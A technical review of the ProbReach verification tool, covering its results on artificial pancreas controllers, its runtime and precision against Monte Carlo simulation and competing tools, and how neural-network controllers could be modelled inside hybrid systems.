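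C1 raises the largest safe single meal only from 75 to 88 grams, and this limit explains most of its remaining failures. If meal sizes are normally distributed with a mean of 60 grams and a standard deviation of 20, the first meal exceeds 88.1 grams with a probability of 0.08, while C1's total failure probability is about 0.10. With the basal rate alone, the first meal exceeds the 75-gram limit with a probability of only 0.23, so most failures come from later meals, which arrive before glucose has returned to normal. The controllers help mainly by preventing this build-up. In the one-day test, C1 and C3 even handled a second meal of 100 grams, presumably because insulin from the first meal was still active.

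We cannot rank C1, C2 and C3 by the probabilities in the table. C1's probability was computed for different meals, and C3's, the highest, also counts days with safe glucose and poor control. On the test day C3 kept glucose safe and C2 did not, although C2 was chosen purely for safety on that meal plan. One day is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the search's limited precision. Intervals 0.1 wide cannot reliably separate candidates that differ by a few percentage points, so C2 may well not be the safest controller in the permitted range. Running all three controllers on the same meals with the same goal would have settled the ranking.

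C3 also missed both of its own targets on the test day, with an FI of 3.96 million against a limit of 3.5 million and an FIw of 74.9 billion against 70 billion. This is consistent with the controller's failure rate of about a third of days, and all three meals that day were one standard deviation above their means.

The proofs cover only the basal rate and the single-meal limits, although Smolka and Zuliani describe the controllers as provably safe. For a whole day, the study gives confidence intervals, which put the failure rate at about one day in ten for C1 and one in five for C2. All of these results are for one simulated patient weighing 100 kg, whose body never changes and whose sensor makes no errors. Sensor noise would matter especially for these controllers because they rely heavily on the derivative, and small errors in a signal can cause large errors in its rate of change. The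 printed equations also allow the total insulin rate to become negative, which is impossible with a pump because it cannot remove insulin.

Two years later, *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues, 2019) closed some of these gaps. It considers controllers that take noisy measurements at fixed intervals and hold the dose constant in between. The controller computes each output from its last L outputs, the current error and the previous L errors, which leaves 2L + 1 coefficients to choose. The artificial pancreas is again one of the case studies.

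Their method separates the search for a controller from the safety check. The search uses an ordinary differential equation solver with no error guarantee, because a bad candidate only wastes time. It also discards any controller for which the linear approximation of the controlled system has an eigenvalue outside the unit circle, since Shmarov and colleagues prove that the nonlinear system is then unstable too. Even a stable system can pass through a dangerous state on its way to equilibrium, so a solver with guaranteed precision then computes a new confidence interval for the winning candidate. If this interval differs too much from the search's estimate, the method makes the search's solver more precise. If the probability of staying safe is too low, the method increases L and searches again among controllers with more coefficients.

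## Measured precision and running time

In the theory paper, Shmarov and Zuliani report a set of runs on 24 processor cores. For models with one continuous random parameter and no nondeterministic ones, ProbReach enclosed the probability to within 0.001 in anything from 23 seconds to half an hour:

| Model | Nondeterministic parameters | Jumps | Interval | Width | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
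| Starvation | 0 | 0 | [0.92456, 0.92524] | 0.00068 | 23 |
| Starvation | 1 | 0 | [0.92194, 0.92619] | 0.0042 | 1,152 |
| Prostate therapy | 0 | 1 | [0.47381, 0.47441] | 0.00060 | 737 |
| Prostate therapy | 1 | 1 | [0.47255, 0.47432] | 0.0018 | 89,925 |
| Car collision | 0 | 4 | [0.50639, 0.50723] | 0.00084 | 1,869 |
| Bouncing ball | 2 | 0 | [0.00001, 0.00025] | 0.00024 | 223 |
| Bouncing ball | 2 | 1 | [0.0647, 0.1294] | 0.065 | 1,605 |

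The starvation model tracks fat, muscle and ketones in a fasting body, and its reachability goal is losing 40% of muscle mass within 25 days. In the prostate model, a patient goes on and off hormone therapy as a blood marker crosses two thresholds, and the goal is a relapse within 100 days. In the collision model, one car overtakes another, returns to its lane and brakes. The driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes with random strength.

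In the rows with nondeterministic parameters, the width includes real variation in the probability. For example, the ball's probability after one jump depends on a starting position that can be anywhere between −5 and 5.

Letting one growth rate in the prostate model vary between 0.0197 and 0.0204, instead of fixing it at 0.0197, raised the running time from 12 minutes to 25 hours. Part of the increase comes from epsilon, which Shmarov and Zuliani set ten times lower for the longer run. With nondeterministic parameters, this version of ProbReach treats epsilon as a limit on the size of the boxes. The probability intervals from the two runs overlap, as they should, because the fixed rate is one of the permitted rates and its probability has to lie in both.

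### Comparison with simulation

Shmarov and Zuliani checked these results with Monte Carlo simulation in MATLAB. The simulations took 2,868 seconds for starvation, 5,700 for prostate therapy and 32,201 for the collision, and gave intervals 12 to 33 times as wide as ProbReach's.

The comparison favors ProbReach in several ways. ProbReach is compiled C++ and ran on 24 cores, while MATLAB used one. Assuming the typical parallel speed-up of about nine, ProbReach would have needed about 6,600 seconds on a single core for the prostate model, longer than the simulation took. The simulation's sample sizes also come from the Chernoff-Hoeffding formula, which allows for the worst case. The formula gives 92,104 runs for the starvation model, but by the normal approximation about 18,400 would be enough for a 99% interval of the same width.

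On the other hand, the simulated intervals are much wider. We can estimate how long a simulation would take to match ProbReach's width, using MATLAB's measured time per run and the smaller sample sizes:

| Model | Width | ProbReach, one core | Simulation, one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starvation | 0.00068 | 3.5 minutes | 1.4 days |
| Prostate therapy | 0.00060 | 1.8 hours | 52 days |
| Car collision | 0.00084 | 4.7 hours | 38 days |

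So at these widths ProbReach needs a few hundred times less computation. Using a simulator faster than MATLAB or accepting a wider interval would reduce the advantage.

For the car collision, the Monte Carlo interval, [0.49663, 0.50663], covers only part of ProbReach's enclosure, [0.50639, 0.50723]. The theory paper also says that all the Monte Carlo intervals cover the enclosures, and that this confirms the program is correct. The estimate at the centre of the car collision interval is at least 2.9 standard errors below the enclosure, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in 200 attempts.

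The tool paper's results for a model of insulin and glucose show a similar gap. Shmarov and Zuliani report a simulated interval that starts at 0.99706 and has a half-width of 0.0025, so the estimate was 0.99956. That is about three standard errors below the enclosure, [0.999657, 0.999712]. MATLAB's ordinary differential equation solvers have no guaranteed error bound, so simulation error may explain both gaps, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

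### Enclosures a billionth wide

For simpler models, the tool paper reports enclosures no wider than 0.000000001. Some of these models have a closed form, so we can check the enclosures against exact values. In this version of the bouncing ball, the launch speed has mean 20, the angle is 45 degrees, and the ball keeps 0.9 of its speed at each bounce. The paper's appendix gives the launch speed a variance of 1, but with that variance the ball would practically never reach 100 in its first flight. All four published probabilities fit a standard deviation of 3, so we use that for the exact values below.

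The thermostat starts in cooling mode at a normally distributed temperature with mean 30 and standard deviation 1. The goal is a temperature between 19.9 and 20.1 in heating mode after 0.6 seconds.

| Model | Jumps | ProbReach's enclosure | Exact value | Simulated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0 | [0.0000821757, 0.0000821762] | 0.0000821759 | 0.0000822003 |
| Ball | 1 | [0.1379483631, 0.1379483641] | 0.1379456 | 0.1379449 |
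| Ball | 2 | [0.5086896050, 0.5086896060] | 0.5086952 | 0.5086939 |
| Ball | 3 | [0.7387674005, 0.7387674013] | 0.7387691 | 0.7387684 |
| Thermostat | 1 | [0.0066784446, 0.0066784456] | 0.0066795 | 0.0066795 |

Only the first enclosure contains the exact value. The others miss it by one to six millionths, thousands of times their width.

Rounding to six significant digits would explain all four errors. After one bounce, the ball reaches the goal if its launch speed was at least 23.26879. Rounded to six digits, every speed from 23.26875 upwards becomes 23.2688 or more, and so appears to reach the goal. A threshold of 23.26875 gives a probability of 0.137948364, which lies inside ProbReach's enclosure. The same calculation for the other three cases also gives probabilities inside ProbReach's enclosures.

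A C++ program prints numbers to six significant digits by default, and ProbReach passes each box to the solver in a text file. The solver therefore probably tested a slightly different box from the one whose probability ProbReach added or subtracted. The solver would still give definite answers for very small boxes, so the enclosure would keep shrinking, but around the wrong number. This would also explain why the narrow enclosure in the thesis for K = 0.7 misses the exact probability. Rounding the speeds in that case gives about 0.3929606, which is inside the enclosure.

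For the ball, the rounding can shift the probability by at most about 0.000007, so it rarely matters for an enclosure 0.001 wide. A simple fix is to write more digits and round each box outwards so that the solver's box always contains the original.

The simulations could have exposed the fault. With 230 billion runs per row, every estimate in the table is within 1.3 standard errors of the exact value, while the thermostat enclosure is six standard errors from its estimate. But the Chernoff-Hoeffding intervals around the estimates were 0.00001 wide, which was wide enough to contain the faulty enclosures too.

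### A one-in-ten-million event

Shmarov and Zuliani conclude in the tool paper that ProbReach is very efficient for rare events. Their example is a thermostat that waits 0.1 seconds before each switch. The event is that, after 1.7 seconds, the thermostat is heating and the temperature is between 19.9 and 20.1 degrees. By the closed-form solution, this happens only if the starting temperature was between 24.31 and 24.80 degrees, more than five standard deviations below the mean, so the probability is about 0.000000095.

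ProbReach took 268 seconds on one core to return an enclosure from 9.440 × 10⁻⁸ to 9.519 × 10⁻⁸, which contains the exact value of 9.505 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding has almost no effect here because very few starting temperatures fall near the thresholds.

For a confidence interval 10⁻⁹ wide at 99.999% confidence, the paper uses the Chernoff-Hoeffding formula to get a sample size of 2.3 × 10¹⁹. The MATLAB simulation does about 7 million runs per second, so this would take 100,000 years. But the formula doesn't account for how little the outcomes vary when nearly all of them are misses. A normal-approximation interval of the same width needs about 7 × 10¹² runs, which would take 12 days. ProbReach is about 4,000 times faster than simulation with that sample size, and ten billion times faster than simulation with the published one.

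The simulation that Shmarov and Zuliani ran also supports a narrower confidence interval than the one they report. Its estimate corresponds to 21,732 hits in 230 billion runs. The paper gives the interval as [0, 5.1 × 10⁻⁶], but the normal approximation gives 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ at the same confidence.

Importance sampling could eliminate ProbReach's speed advantage. It draws more often from the region where the rare event occurs and gives each draw a smaller weight to compensate. If we draw starting temperatures uniformly between 24 and 25 degrees, about 1.5 million runs are enough for the same width and confidence. We would first have to know where the event occurs, which is easy with one parameter but can be very hard with many. ProbReach found the region without being told where to look, and it also rules out the event everywhere else in the range it tests.

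For the insulin-glucose model, correcting the sample size reverses the paper's conclusion. Shmarov and Zuliani acknowledge that simulation was faster for wide intervals, but argue that ProbReach is faster at a width of 0.0001, where they calculate that simulation would need 1.4 billion samples for 99.9% confidence. About 1.4 million are enough, because the probability is so close to 1. MATLAB would simulate those in 10 days on one core, while ProbReach took 40 days.

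### What more jumps and more parameters cost

ProbReach runs more slowly at greater depth, but the slowdown varies by model. In the tool paper, the ball took 64 seconds on one core with no bounces, 192 with one, 927 with two and 3,806 with three. The two-mode thermostat took 71 seconds with one jump and 364 with seven.

With one random parameter, running time grows much more slowly than precision because only one mixed box remains around each threshold. For a ball that lands on a spring-mounted platform, reducing epsilon from 0.01 to 0.000000001 made the interval millions of times narrower, while the time rose about 120-fold, from 70 to 8,332 seconds. In the insulin-glucose model, reducing epsilon from 0.01 to 0.0001 increased the time by only a quarter.

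With more parameters, boxes pile up along the boundary of the goal set. To see why their number grows with (1/epsilon)ⁿ⁻¹, rescale each of the n random parameters so that it is uniform between 0 and 1. The volume of a region is then its probability. Suppose that the boundary is smooth and has area A (or length A, if n = 2), and divide the space into cubes with sides of length s:

- The boundary passes through about A/sⁿ⁻¹ cubes.
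- Each cube has probability sⁿ, so the undecided probability is about A × s.
- For a width of epsilon, s must therefore be about epsilon/A.
- This leaves about Aⁿ/epsilonⁿ⁻¹ cubes along the boundary.

The number of draws in the statistical mode grows with 1/epsilon² for any n, so the two modes' exponents are equal at n = 3. Which mode is faster for that n depends on the shape of the boundary and the time per solver call.

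Shmarov timed both modes in his thesis on models with up to four random parameters. Where a model has nondeterministic parameters, the formal mode returned many enclosures, one for each piece of their range, and the time for the statistical mode is the sum of two searches, for the highest and the lowest probability:

| Model | Random | Nondeterministic | Enclosures | Formal mode (s) | Statistical mode (s) |
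|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 1 | 1 | 32 | 30,018 | 4,606 |
| Collision, basic | 1 | 1 | 64 | 1,080 | 53,412 |
| Collision, extended | 2 | 1 | 32 | 128,220 | 93,557 |
| Collision, advanced | 2 | 2 | 256 | 119,074 | 37,409 |
| Psoriasis therapy | 1 | 1 | 32 | 251,380 | 61,191 |
| Anaesthesia | 4 | 0 | 1 | 80,823 | 407 |

The rows do not isolate the effect of the number of parameters on running time, because the settings and the resulting widths differ. The extended collision model took only 1,080 seconds with a solver precision ten times coarser, but its enclosures were almost three times as wide. The equations also affect running time. The psoriasis model took the longest, with only one random parameter but six nonlinear differential equations and nine jumps.

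Of the three collision models, the advanced one took the least time in the statistical mode, although it has the most parameters. The searches for the psoriasis model were quick partly because their intervals were 0.1 wide.

Anaesthesia is the clearest test of scaling, since all four of its parameters are random. Shmarov first asked for a width of 0.01. After 360 hours ProbReach had not reached it, and the list of boxes filled almost 10 gigabytes of memory. With epsilon set to 0.05, he got an enclosure 0.0325 wide in 22 hours. By the formula above, narrowing this to 0.01 takes 3.25³, or about 34, times as many boxes, and would take about 32 days. If Shmarov measured both times in the same way, his first run lasted about half as long as needed. Sampling gave an interval 0.01 wide in under seven minutes.

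### The program

A ProbReach model is a text file in the PDRH format, which extends the input format of dReach with random parameters. The file gives a range for every variable and a distribution for every random parameter. For each mode, it lists the differential equations and the jumps, with their conditions and resets. It ends with the initial state and the goal. The ball model from the thesis takes about 30 lines.

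The requested depth has to match how the goal is written in the file. In the ball's file, the goal condition requires the current mode's clock to be at zero, so ProbReach checks the distance just after the second bounce. The user therefore has to request a depth of 2, although the same question would have depth 1 if the goal were the moment of landing.

The version described in the thesis has about 10,000 lines of C++. It uses the CAPD library for interval arithmetic and the GNU Scientific Library for random draws. The solver, dReal or iSAT-ODE, is a separate program. For each check with dReal, ProbReach writes a formula to a file, runs the solver and reads the answer from the solver's text output. Supporting another solver requires two new components, one to write formulas in its format and one to run it and interpret its output.

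Boxes are independent, so ProbReach can test many at once. Shmarov and Zuliani report a speed-up of 8 to 10 times on 24 cores, but in their table it ranges from about 3, for the most precise run on the spring-mounted platform, to 17, for one of the insulin-glucose runs. The speed-up stays below 24 partly because ProbReach sets undecided boxes aside until it has tested all the others in the round, so cores that finish early sit idle. Shmarov proposed a scheduler that assigns boxes as cores become free, but left it to future work.

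Shmarov and Zuliani published the source code on GitHub under the GNU General Public License, and the program needs no commercial software. Shmarov names the two solvers in his chapter on the program but gives no version numbers. This makes ProbReach harder to rebuild, because a solver release that changes its input format or the wording of its answers can stop the solver from working with ProbReach.

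## Other methods for computing the same probabilities

ProbReach accepts nonlinear differential equations and returns an interval guaranteed to contain the true probability, but every random quantity in the model must be fixed before the run starts. Some other methods allow new randomness at every step but don't allow differential equations. Others accept much the same models as ProbReach but return a weaker result, such as an upper bound or an estimate.

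### Formulas that have a probability

Fränzle, Hermanns and Teige introduced stochastic satisfiability modulo theories (SSMT) in 2008 to analyse hybrid systems with probabilistic jumps. An SSMT formula has a probability rather than a truth value, because it can contain a randomised quantifier, "for a random y with this distribution".

We work out the probability from the inside. Once every variable has a value, the formula counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. "There is" takes the maximum over the values of its variable, and a randomised quantifier takes the average, weighted by probability. For example, let z and r each be 0 or 1, where r is random and equals 1 with probability 0.3:

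∃z, random r: z = r

With z = 0 the equation holds with probability 0.7, and with z = 1 it holds with probability 0.3, so the formula has probability 0.7. If the quantifiers are reversed, as in "random r, ∃z: z = r", z is chosen after r is known and can always match it, so the probability is 1.

A formula that alternates the two quantifiers can describe a controller that reacts to chance events during the run. ProbReach cannot represent such a controller's choices as nondeterministic parameters, because the values of these parameters cannot depend on those of the random parameters.

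The tool SiSAT solves SSMT formulas with guaranteed numerical accuracy, but its random variables can have only finitely many values, which excludes a normally distributed launch speed. Gao and Fränzle (2015), in *Verification of Stochastic Systems by Stochastic Satisfiability Modulo Theories with Continuous Domain*, remove this restriction by replacing the weighted average with an integral. (This is Yang Gao. The Gao of the delta-decision papers is Sicun Gao.)

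Like ProbReach, their solver splits the space into boxes and narrows a lower and an upper bound on the probability. The user supplies a threshold and an accuracy, and the solver reports whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If the probability differs from the threshold by less than the accuracy, the solver may return "inconclusive".

In their worked example, the formula looks for an x between −10 and 10, with y uniform between 5 and 25 and z uniform between −10 and 10. Four conditions must hold:

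- x > 3 or y < 1
- z > x² + 2 or y ≤ 20
- x² > 49 or y > 7x
- x < 6 or y ≥ z

Since y is at least 5, the first condition requires x > 3. Then x² + 2 is more than 11 and z is at most 11, so the second condition requires y ≤ 20. The third requires x > 7, because 7x is above 21. The fourth then requires y ≥ z. The formula therefore has the same probability for every x above 7, which is the chance that z ≤ y ≤ 20, or 0.71875.

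Gao and Fränzle begin with two boxes, one where y is between 10 and 20 and is certainly at least z, and one where y is between 5 and 10 and may be less than z. These boxes give a lower bound of 0.495 and an upper bound of 0.75 on the probability. The lower bound is enough to show that the probability is above a threshold of 0.45. For a threshold of 0.7, they use 482 boxes and get [0.7181, 0.7191], which contains the exact value.

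The conditions can use nonlinear arithmetic but not differential equations. The ball launched at a fixed angle would fit, because its landing distance has a closed form, but the insulin model would not, because we have no such formula for the glucose level. A modeller could approximate the differential equations with small time steps, but the solver's guarantee would not cover the approximation error. Shmarov's main objection to CSiSAT, the tool for continuous domains, is that it does not support differential equations. He also notes that it requires random variables with a bounded range. The implementation that Gao and Fränzle described in 2015 was a MATLAB prototype for a single thermostat problem.

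### Sampling with one-sided answers

SReach (Wang, Zuliani and colleagues, 2014) accepts nonlinear differential equations. It draws a value for each random variable, runs dReach on the resulting system, and counts every "delta-sat" result as a hit. It repeats this until a statistical test's stopping condition is met.

SReach can handle many random variables because it samples them. A model of prostate cancer therapy and a quadcopter model with 14 differential equations each have six random variables. SReach took 826 seconds per sample on the quadcopter model, so the solver calls are the bottleneck there.

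SReach also allows jumps with random outcomes. Suppose a jump sets x to 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. SReach adds a random variable r, which is 1 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3, and replaces the jump with two ordinary jumps, one requiring r = 1 and the other r = 2. The outcome probabilities may also be random, and so may the value that a jump assigns to a variable. If all the random variables are discrete, the same draw often recurs, so SReach stores dReach's results and reuses them. In one test with 658 draws, this cut the running time from 11,291 to 3,296 seconds.

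In SReach, a "delta-sat" result doesn't guarantee that the sampled system reaches the unsafe region, as the definition in Wang and colleagues' appendix implies. The method therefore doesn't support their claims that SReach always decides correctly whether a sampled system reaches that region, and that its error relative to the real probability can be arbitrarily small. Shmarov objects that, because of these false results, SReach's confidence interval is for an over-approximation of the probability.

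Wang and colleagues do acknowledge an over-approximation, but for a different reason, which is that SReach fixes the outcomes of probabilistic jumps in advance. If the system also allows nondeterministic choices, the solver searches for favourable ones with all the random outcomes already known. Nondeterministic parameters cause the same problem because SReach leaves their values to the solver. In the example with z = r, SReach would estimate a probability of 1, although no fixed z gives a probability above 0.7.

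The effect of the false alarms depends on the model. They would hardly change the estimate for the ball, because ProbReach's statistical mode left almost no draws undecided. But for the earlier system with the goal −pt > 0 and a uniform p, they could push SReach's estimate close to 1 at any delta, although the exact probability is 0.5.

An overestimate is cautious when the goal is an unsafe state, but in the prostate therapy model the goal is to prevent a relapse. SReach estimated a probability of 0.996 for one pair of treatment thresholds, after 240 hits in 240 draws. Any false alarms among these hits would make the treatment look better than it is. ProbReach avoids this by computing a separate lower estimate.

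### Bounding a whole distribution

A probability box, or p-box, consists of two curves that enclose the cumulative distribution function of a quantity. Enszer and Stadtherr compute p-boxes for the solutions of differential equations using validated integration, which takes an interval of parameter values and returns an interval that is certain to contain the solution for each of those values.

Suppose we want the probability that the ball, launched at 45 degrees, has covered a distance of at least 39.6 after two seconds, before it first lands. This happens if its launch speed is at least 28, which has probability 0.159. To bound this probability, we can divide the speeds into ten slices that each have probability 0.1, and compute an interval of distances for each slice. Only the fastest slice, with speeds above 28.8, has all its distances above 39.6. The next slice, from 27.5 to 28.8, contains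 speeds on both sides of 28, so the probability is between 0.1 and 0.2. With a hundred slices, the bounds would be 0.15 and 0.16.

The same slices also give bounds for every other distance, whereas ProbReach would need a new run for each. However, ProbReach can focus its computation around the single threshold of interest.

The error comes from the width of the slices and from the integration, which may return wider intervals than necessary, so that more of them overlap the threshold. Shmarov points out that the resulting p-box can be quite large and that it is unclear what guarantee the method gives on its size. He also notes that the method requires random parameters with a bounded range and applies only to systems of differential equations, so it does not cover the jumps of a hybrid system.

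### Replacing the state space with finitely many states

FAUST² handles discrete-time models with noise at every step. It divides the state space into cells and builds a finite Markov model, in which the probability of moving to each cell depends only on the current cell. Standard algorithms can then compute the probability of reaching the goal.

The error arises because the points in a cell do not all have the same transition probabilities. Suppose a temperature changes at every step by normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the cells are 0.01 degrees wide. If we compute the probabilities from the centre of each cell, the true temperature is at most 0.005 degrees away. This shift changes the probability of landing in any given set by at most 0.002. These errors add up, so the bound after 100 steps is 0.2. Making the cells ten times narrower reduces the bound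 to 0.02, but with three state variables this requires a thousand times as many cells.

This error bound relies on the noise. In a ProbReach model, nothing random happens after the start, so two neighbouring states each move to a single, different place. The probability of landing in a set that contains only one of those places is 1 from one state and 0 from the other, so the bound becomes useless. FAUST² and ProbReach therefore suit nearly opposite kinds of model.

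*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents results from an annual competition of verification tools. Two of the newer tools, IMPaCT and IntervalMDP.jl, store a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. If the range covers the probability from every point in the cell, the bounds on the final probability account for the error from the division into cells.

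ProHVer also builds a finite model, but for hybrid systems in continuous time. It replaces a continuous random variable with a random choice among intervals and allows any value within the chosen interval. The tool PHAVer then computes which states the system can reach. According to *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Abate, Blom and colleagues, 2021), ProHVer accepts linear differential equations and guarantees an upper bound on the probability.

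The error comes from the free choice within each interval and from PHAVer's overestimates of the reachable states. Both raise the result, so it is still a valid upper bound, but the method doesn't measure how far the exact probability is below it. With the ten slices from the previous example, ProHVer's method would give an upper bound of 0.2 at best, and no lower bound.

Simpler dynamics can make borderline cases easier to decide. One of Saarland University's *Case Studies* for ProHVer is a water tank whose pump should start when the level reaches 10. The signal to the pump takes 2 time units with probability 0.95 and 3 with probability 0.05, and the level must not rise above 12. If the tank fills at one unit of height per unit of time, the level reaches exactly 12 with the short delay and 13 with the long one, so the probability of exceeding the limit during the first filling is 0.05. PHAVer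 can use exact arithmetic for such constant rates, so it can establish that the short delay is safe. For ProbReach, this is a borderline case with only a discrete parameter, so its upper bound on the probability could stay at 1.

### Computing the goal set exactly

When all variables change at constant rates, the goal set can have a simple shape. In *Stochastic Hybrid Automata for Power Profile Modeling in Energy Systems*, Willemsen, Remke and Hurink (2026) study whether a battery can meet an uncertain demand. In one example, a home battery supplies 30 watts for 2 time units, then 20 watts for a random time s, then 30 watts for a random time u. The time s is the absolute value of a normal variable with mean 1, and u is uniform between 2 and 5.

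Suppose an ideal battery starts with 200 units of energy, where one unit is one watt for one unit of time. It runs out before the end if

60 + 20s + 30u > 200

The boundary of the goal set is a straight line in the plane of s and u. If the normal variable has a standard deviation of 0.5, integrating over the region beyond the line gives a probability of about 0.335.

The tool hpnmg automates this approach. It represents the goal set exactly, as a collection of polytopes (the higher-dimensional versions of polygons), and then estimates the integral over them by Monte Carlo sampling. ProbReach's formal mode has to approximate the region, but it bounds the integral rigorously. With a nonlinear battery model, the region's boundary would generally be curved, and polytopes would no longer describe it exactly.

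Willemsen and colleagues analyse their models with ProHVer, the simulator modes and RealySt, a tool for optimising reachability probabilities. They do not include ProbReach, although it could easily handle two random durations and two jumps. It would have more trouble with another version of their example, in which a television, a washing machine and an electric car draw power independently, with eight random durations between them. By the rough count for smooth boundaries, ProbReach's formal mode would need on the order of ten million boxes to reach even a width of 0.1.

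### Competitions and newer tools

ProbReach has rarely been compared directly with its alternatives. The *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Abate, Blom and colleagues, 2020), which Shmarov and Zuliani co-wrote, covers the year in which ProbReach first ran a benchmark in the competition's category for stochastic models. This is still the only benchmark it has run there, according to an overview by Abate and colleagues (2025). The benchmark is a sewage system with 35 discrete states and 11 continuous variables, and hpnmg, HYPEG, modes and ProHVer also ran it in 2020. Its dynamics are piecewise linear, so it does not test ProbReach's main advantage, support for nonlinear equations.

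RealySt first took part in the competition in 2022, on a set of minimal examples that ProbReach never ran. There was no competition in this category in 2024, and none of the three tools that joined in 2025 ran the sewage benchmark. The 2025 report adds simplified benchmarks so that more tools can run the same problems.

The 2021 report's entry for StocHy, which works with finite Markov models, calls it the only tool in the category whose guarantees are not statistical. But the same report also describes ProbReach's guaranteed intervals and ProHVer's guaranteed upper bounds.

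Several simulators accept a wider range of models than ProbReach. HYPEG and PyCATSHOO can simulate differential equations with random events during the run, and return statistical estimates. Abate and colleagues describe HYPEG's simulation of such equations as approximate, so a confidence interval based on it does not account for the numerical error.

Simulators can also estimate very small probabilities by splitting, which copies the runs that come close to the goal and continues each copy with new random noise. In the 2025 report, Abate and colleagues apply splitting to two self-driving cars that change lanes at the same time. In one setting, it gave a collision probability of about 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, while ordinary Monte Carlo simulation found no collisions. Splitting in this form cannot help with ProbReach's models, because every copy of a run would follow the same path.

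Newer software may eventually compete with ProbReach's formal mode. *TERA* (2026) presents a Python framework that encloses the solutions of nonlinear differential equations with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval that bounds the error. The framework supports hybrid systems and continuous-time stochastic systems, but support for systems that are both is still in development. Of the tools in the 2021 and 2025 competition reports, only ProbReach is described as combining continuous random parameters, jumps and nonlinear differential equations with a guaranteed interval for the probability.

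| Method | What may be random | Dynamics | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbReach, formal mode | Parameters fixed at the start | Nonlinear differential equations with jumps | Interval contains the exact probability |
| ProbReach, statistical mode | Parameters fixed at the start | Nonlinear differential equations with jumps | Interval contains the exact probability with a stated confidence |
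| SiSAT | Discrete variables, including new ones at each step | Arithmetic constraints | Numerically guaranteed answer |
| CSiSAT | Continuous variables with a bounded range | Arithmetic constraints, no differential equations | Bounds on the formula's probability |
| SReach | Parameters, outcomes of jumps, values after jumps | Nonlinear differential equations with jumps | Confidence interval for an over-approximation |
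| P-boxes | Parameters with a bounded range | Differential equations without jumps | Curves enclose the distribution, but may be far apart |
| FAUST² | Noise at every step | Discrete time | Estimate with a bound on the abstraction error |
| ProHVer | Outcomes of jumps, and continuous variables divided into intervals | Linear differential equations with jumps | Upper bound only |
| hpnmg | Times of random events | Piecewise-linear, with jumps | Estimate with sampling error from the integration |
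| HYPEG | Times of random events | Differential equations with jumps | Statistical estimate that may also contain numerical error |

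## Putting a neural controller inside the model

No published ProbReach study appears to include a neural network. The case studies use PID and linear digital controllers, and the annual verification competition tests neural controllers in a different category from the one ProbReach has competed in. The case for using ProbReach on a neural controller therefore rests on its theory and on examples small enough to work out by hand.

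### Networks as ordinary functions

The definition of a hybrid system in Shmarov's thesis allows any computable function, meaning one that a program can approximate to any precision, in a reset, a jump condition or the goal. A neural network with fixed weights consists of additions, multiplications and an activation function that each neuron applies to its weighted input z. The three most common activation functions are all computable:

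- tanh(z) = (e^z − e^−z) / (e^z + e^−z)
- sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)
- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Combining computable functions gives another computable function, so the network is computable however many layers it has. The formula for a plant with its neural controller is then an ordinary bounded formula, so a delta-complete procedure can handle it.

Differential equations must meet a stricter condition, Lipschitz continuity. The slope of tanh and ReLU never exceeds 1, and that of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so a network built from them also meets this condition.

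ProbReach has in fact already processed sigmoids. In the prostate therapy model, Shmarov and Zuliani use a growth rate that contains the term

α / (1 + e^((k1 − z) k2))

This term is a sigmoid neuron with input z, weight k2 and bias −k1 k2, multiplied by α. A second term has the same form. Both describe how cells respond to a hormone and don't come from a trained network, but the solver has to do the same arithmetic as for a network with two neurons.

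Computable functions are continuous, which excludes some networks. A controller that chooses between "brake" and "don't brake" by picking the higher score has an output that changes abruptly. The modeller can represent this choice with two jumps, one for each outcome of the comparison. Networks that round their numbers to 8 bits are harder to represent, because their output is a step function with very many steps.

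### A controller with one neuron

Suppose a motor has to bring a position x from 2 towards 0. The controller is a single tanh neuron that reads x and outputs −tanh(x), and the motor multiplies this command by its strength, a:

x' = −a tanh(x), x(0) = 2

Motors differ, so a is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The system fails if x is still at least 1 after 2 time units.

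This example has a closed form. The derivative of sinh(x) is cosh(x) times x', which equals −a sinh(x), so

sinh x(t) = sinh(2) e^(−at)

The system therefore fails when sinh(2) e^(−2a) ≥ sinh(1), which means a ≤ 0.5635. This threshold is 2.18 standard deviations below the mean, so the failure probability is 0.0145.

For ProbReach, the modeller has to write the goal carefully. The obvious version, "t = 2 and x ≥ 1", contains an equation, which could let a solver return "delta-sat" for Miss on every box. Since x never rises when a is at least 0, the goal "t ≥ 2 and x ≥ 1" with a time limit of 3 has the same answer and contains no equation.

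Let the truncated range of a be 0 to 2. If there are no false alarms, the first six splits go like this:

| Split at | Interval decided | Outcome | Enclosure | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | safe | [0, 0.5] | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | fails | [0.0062, 0.5] | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | safe | [0.0062, 0.1057] | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 0.625 to 0.75 | safe | [0.0062, 0.0304] | 0.5 to 0.625 |
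| 0.5625 | 0.5 to 0.5625 | fails | [0.0143, 0.0304] | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 0.59375 | 0.59375 to 0.625 | safe | [0.0143, 0.0212] | 0.5625 to 0.59375 |

After three more splits, only the interval from 0.5625 to 0.5664 is undecided, and the enclosure is [0.0143, 0.0151]. ProbReach would have tested 19 boxes by then. There are no jumps, so it would need one solver call for each safe box and two for each of the others, or 31 calls in total.

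### Updating the command at fixed intervals

A digital controller holds each command until the next update. To model this, we add two variables to the plant: the command u, which stays constant within a mode, and a clock, which runs at rate 1. When the clock reaches the control period h, a jump sets u to the network's output for the current state and resets the clock to zero. We can model a network with memory the same way by adding variables for its internal state that change only at the jumps.

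A clock passes h only once in each mode, so the jump is deterministic. The model also needs no invariants, because a system that does not jump at that moment can never jump later. The model therefore meets both conditions under which the fail formulas lose nothing.

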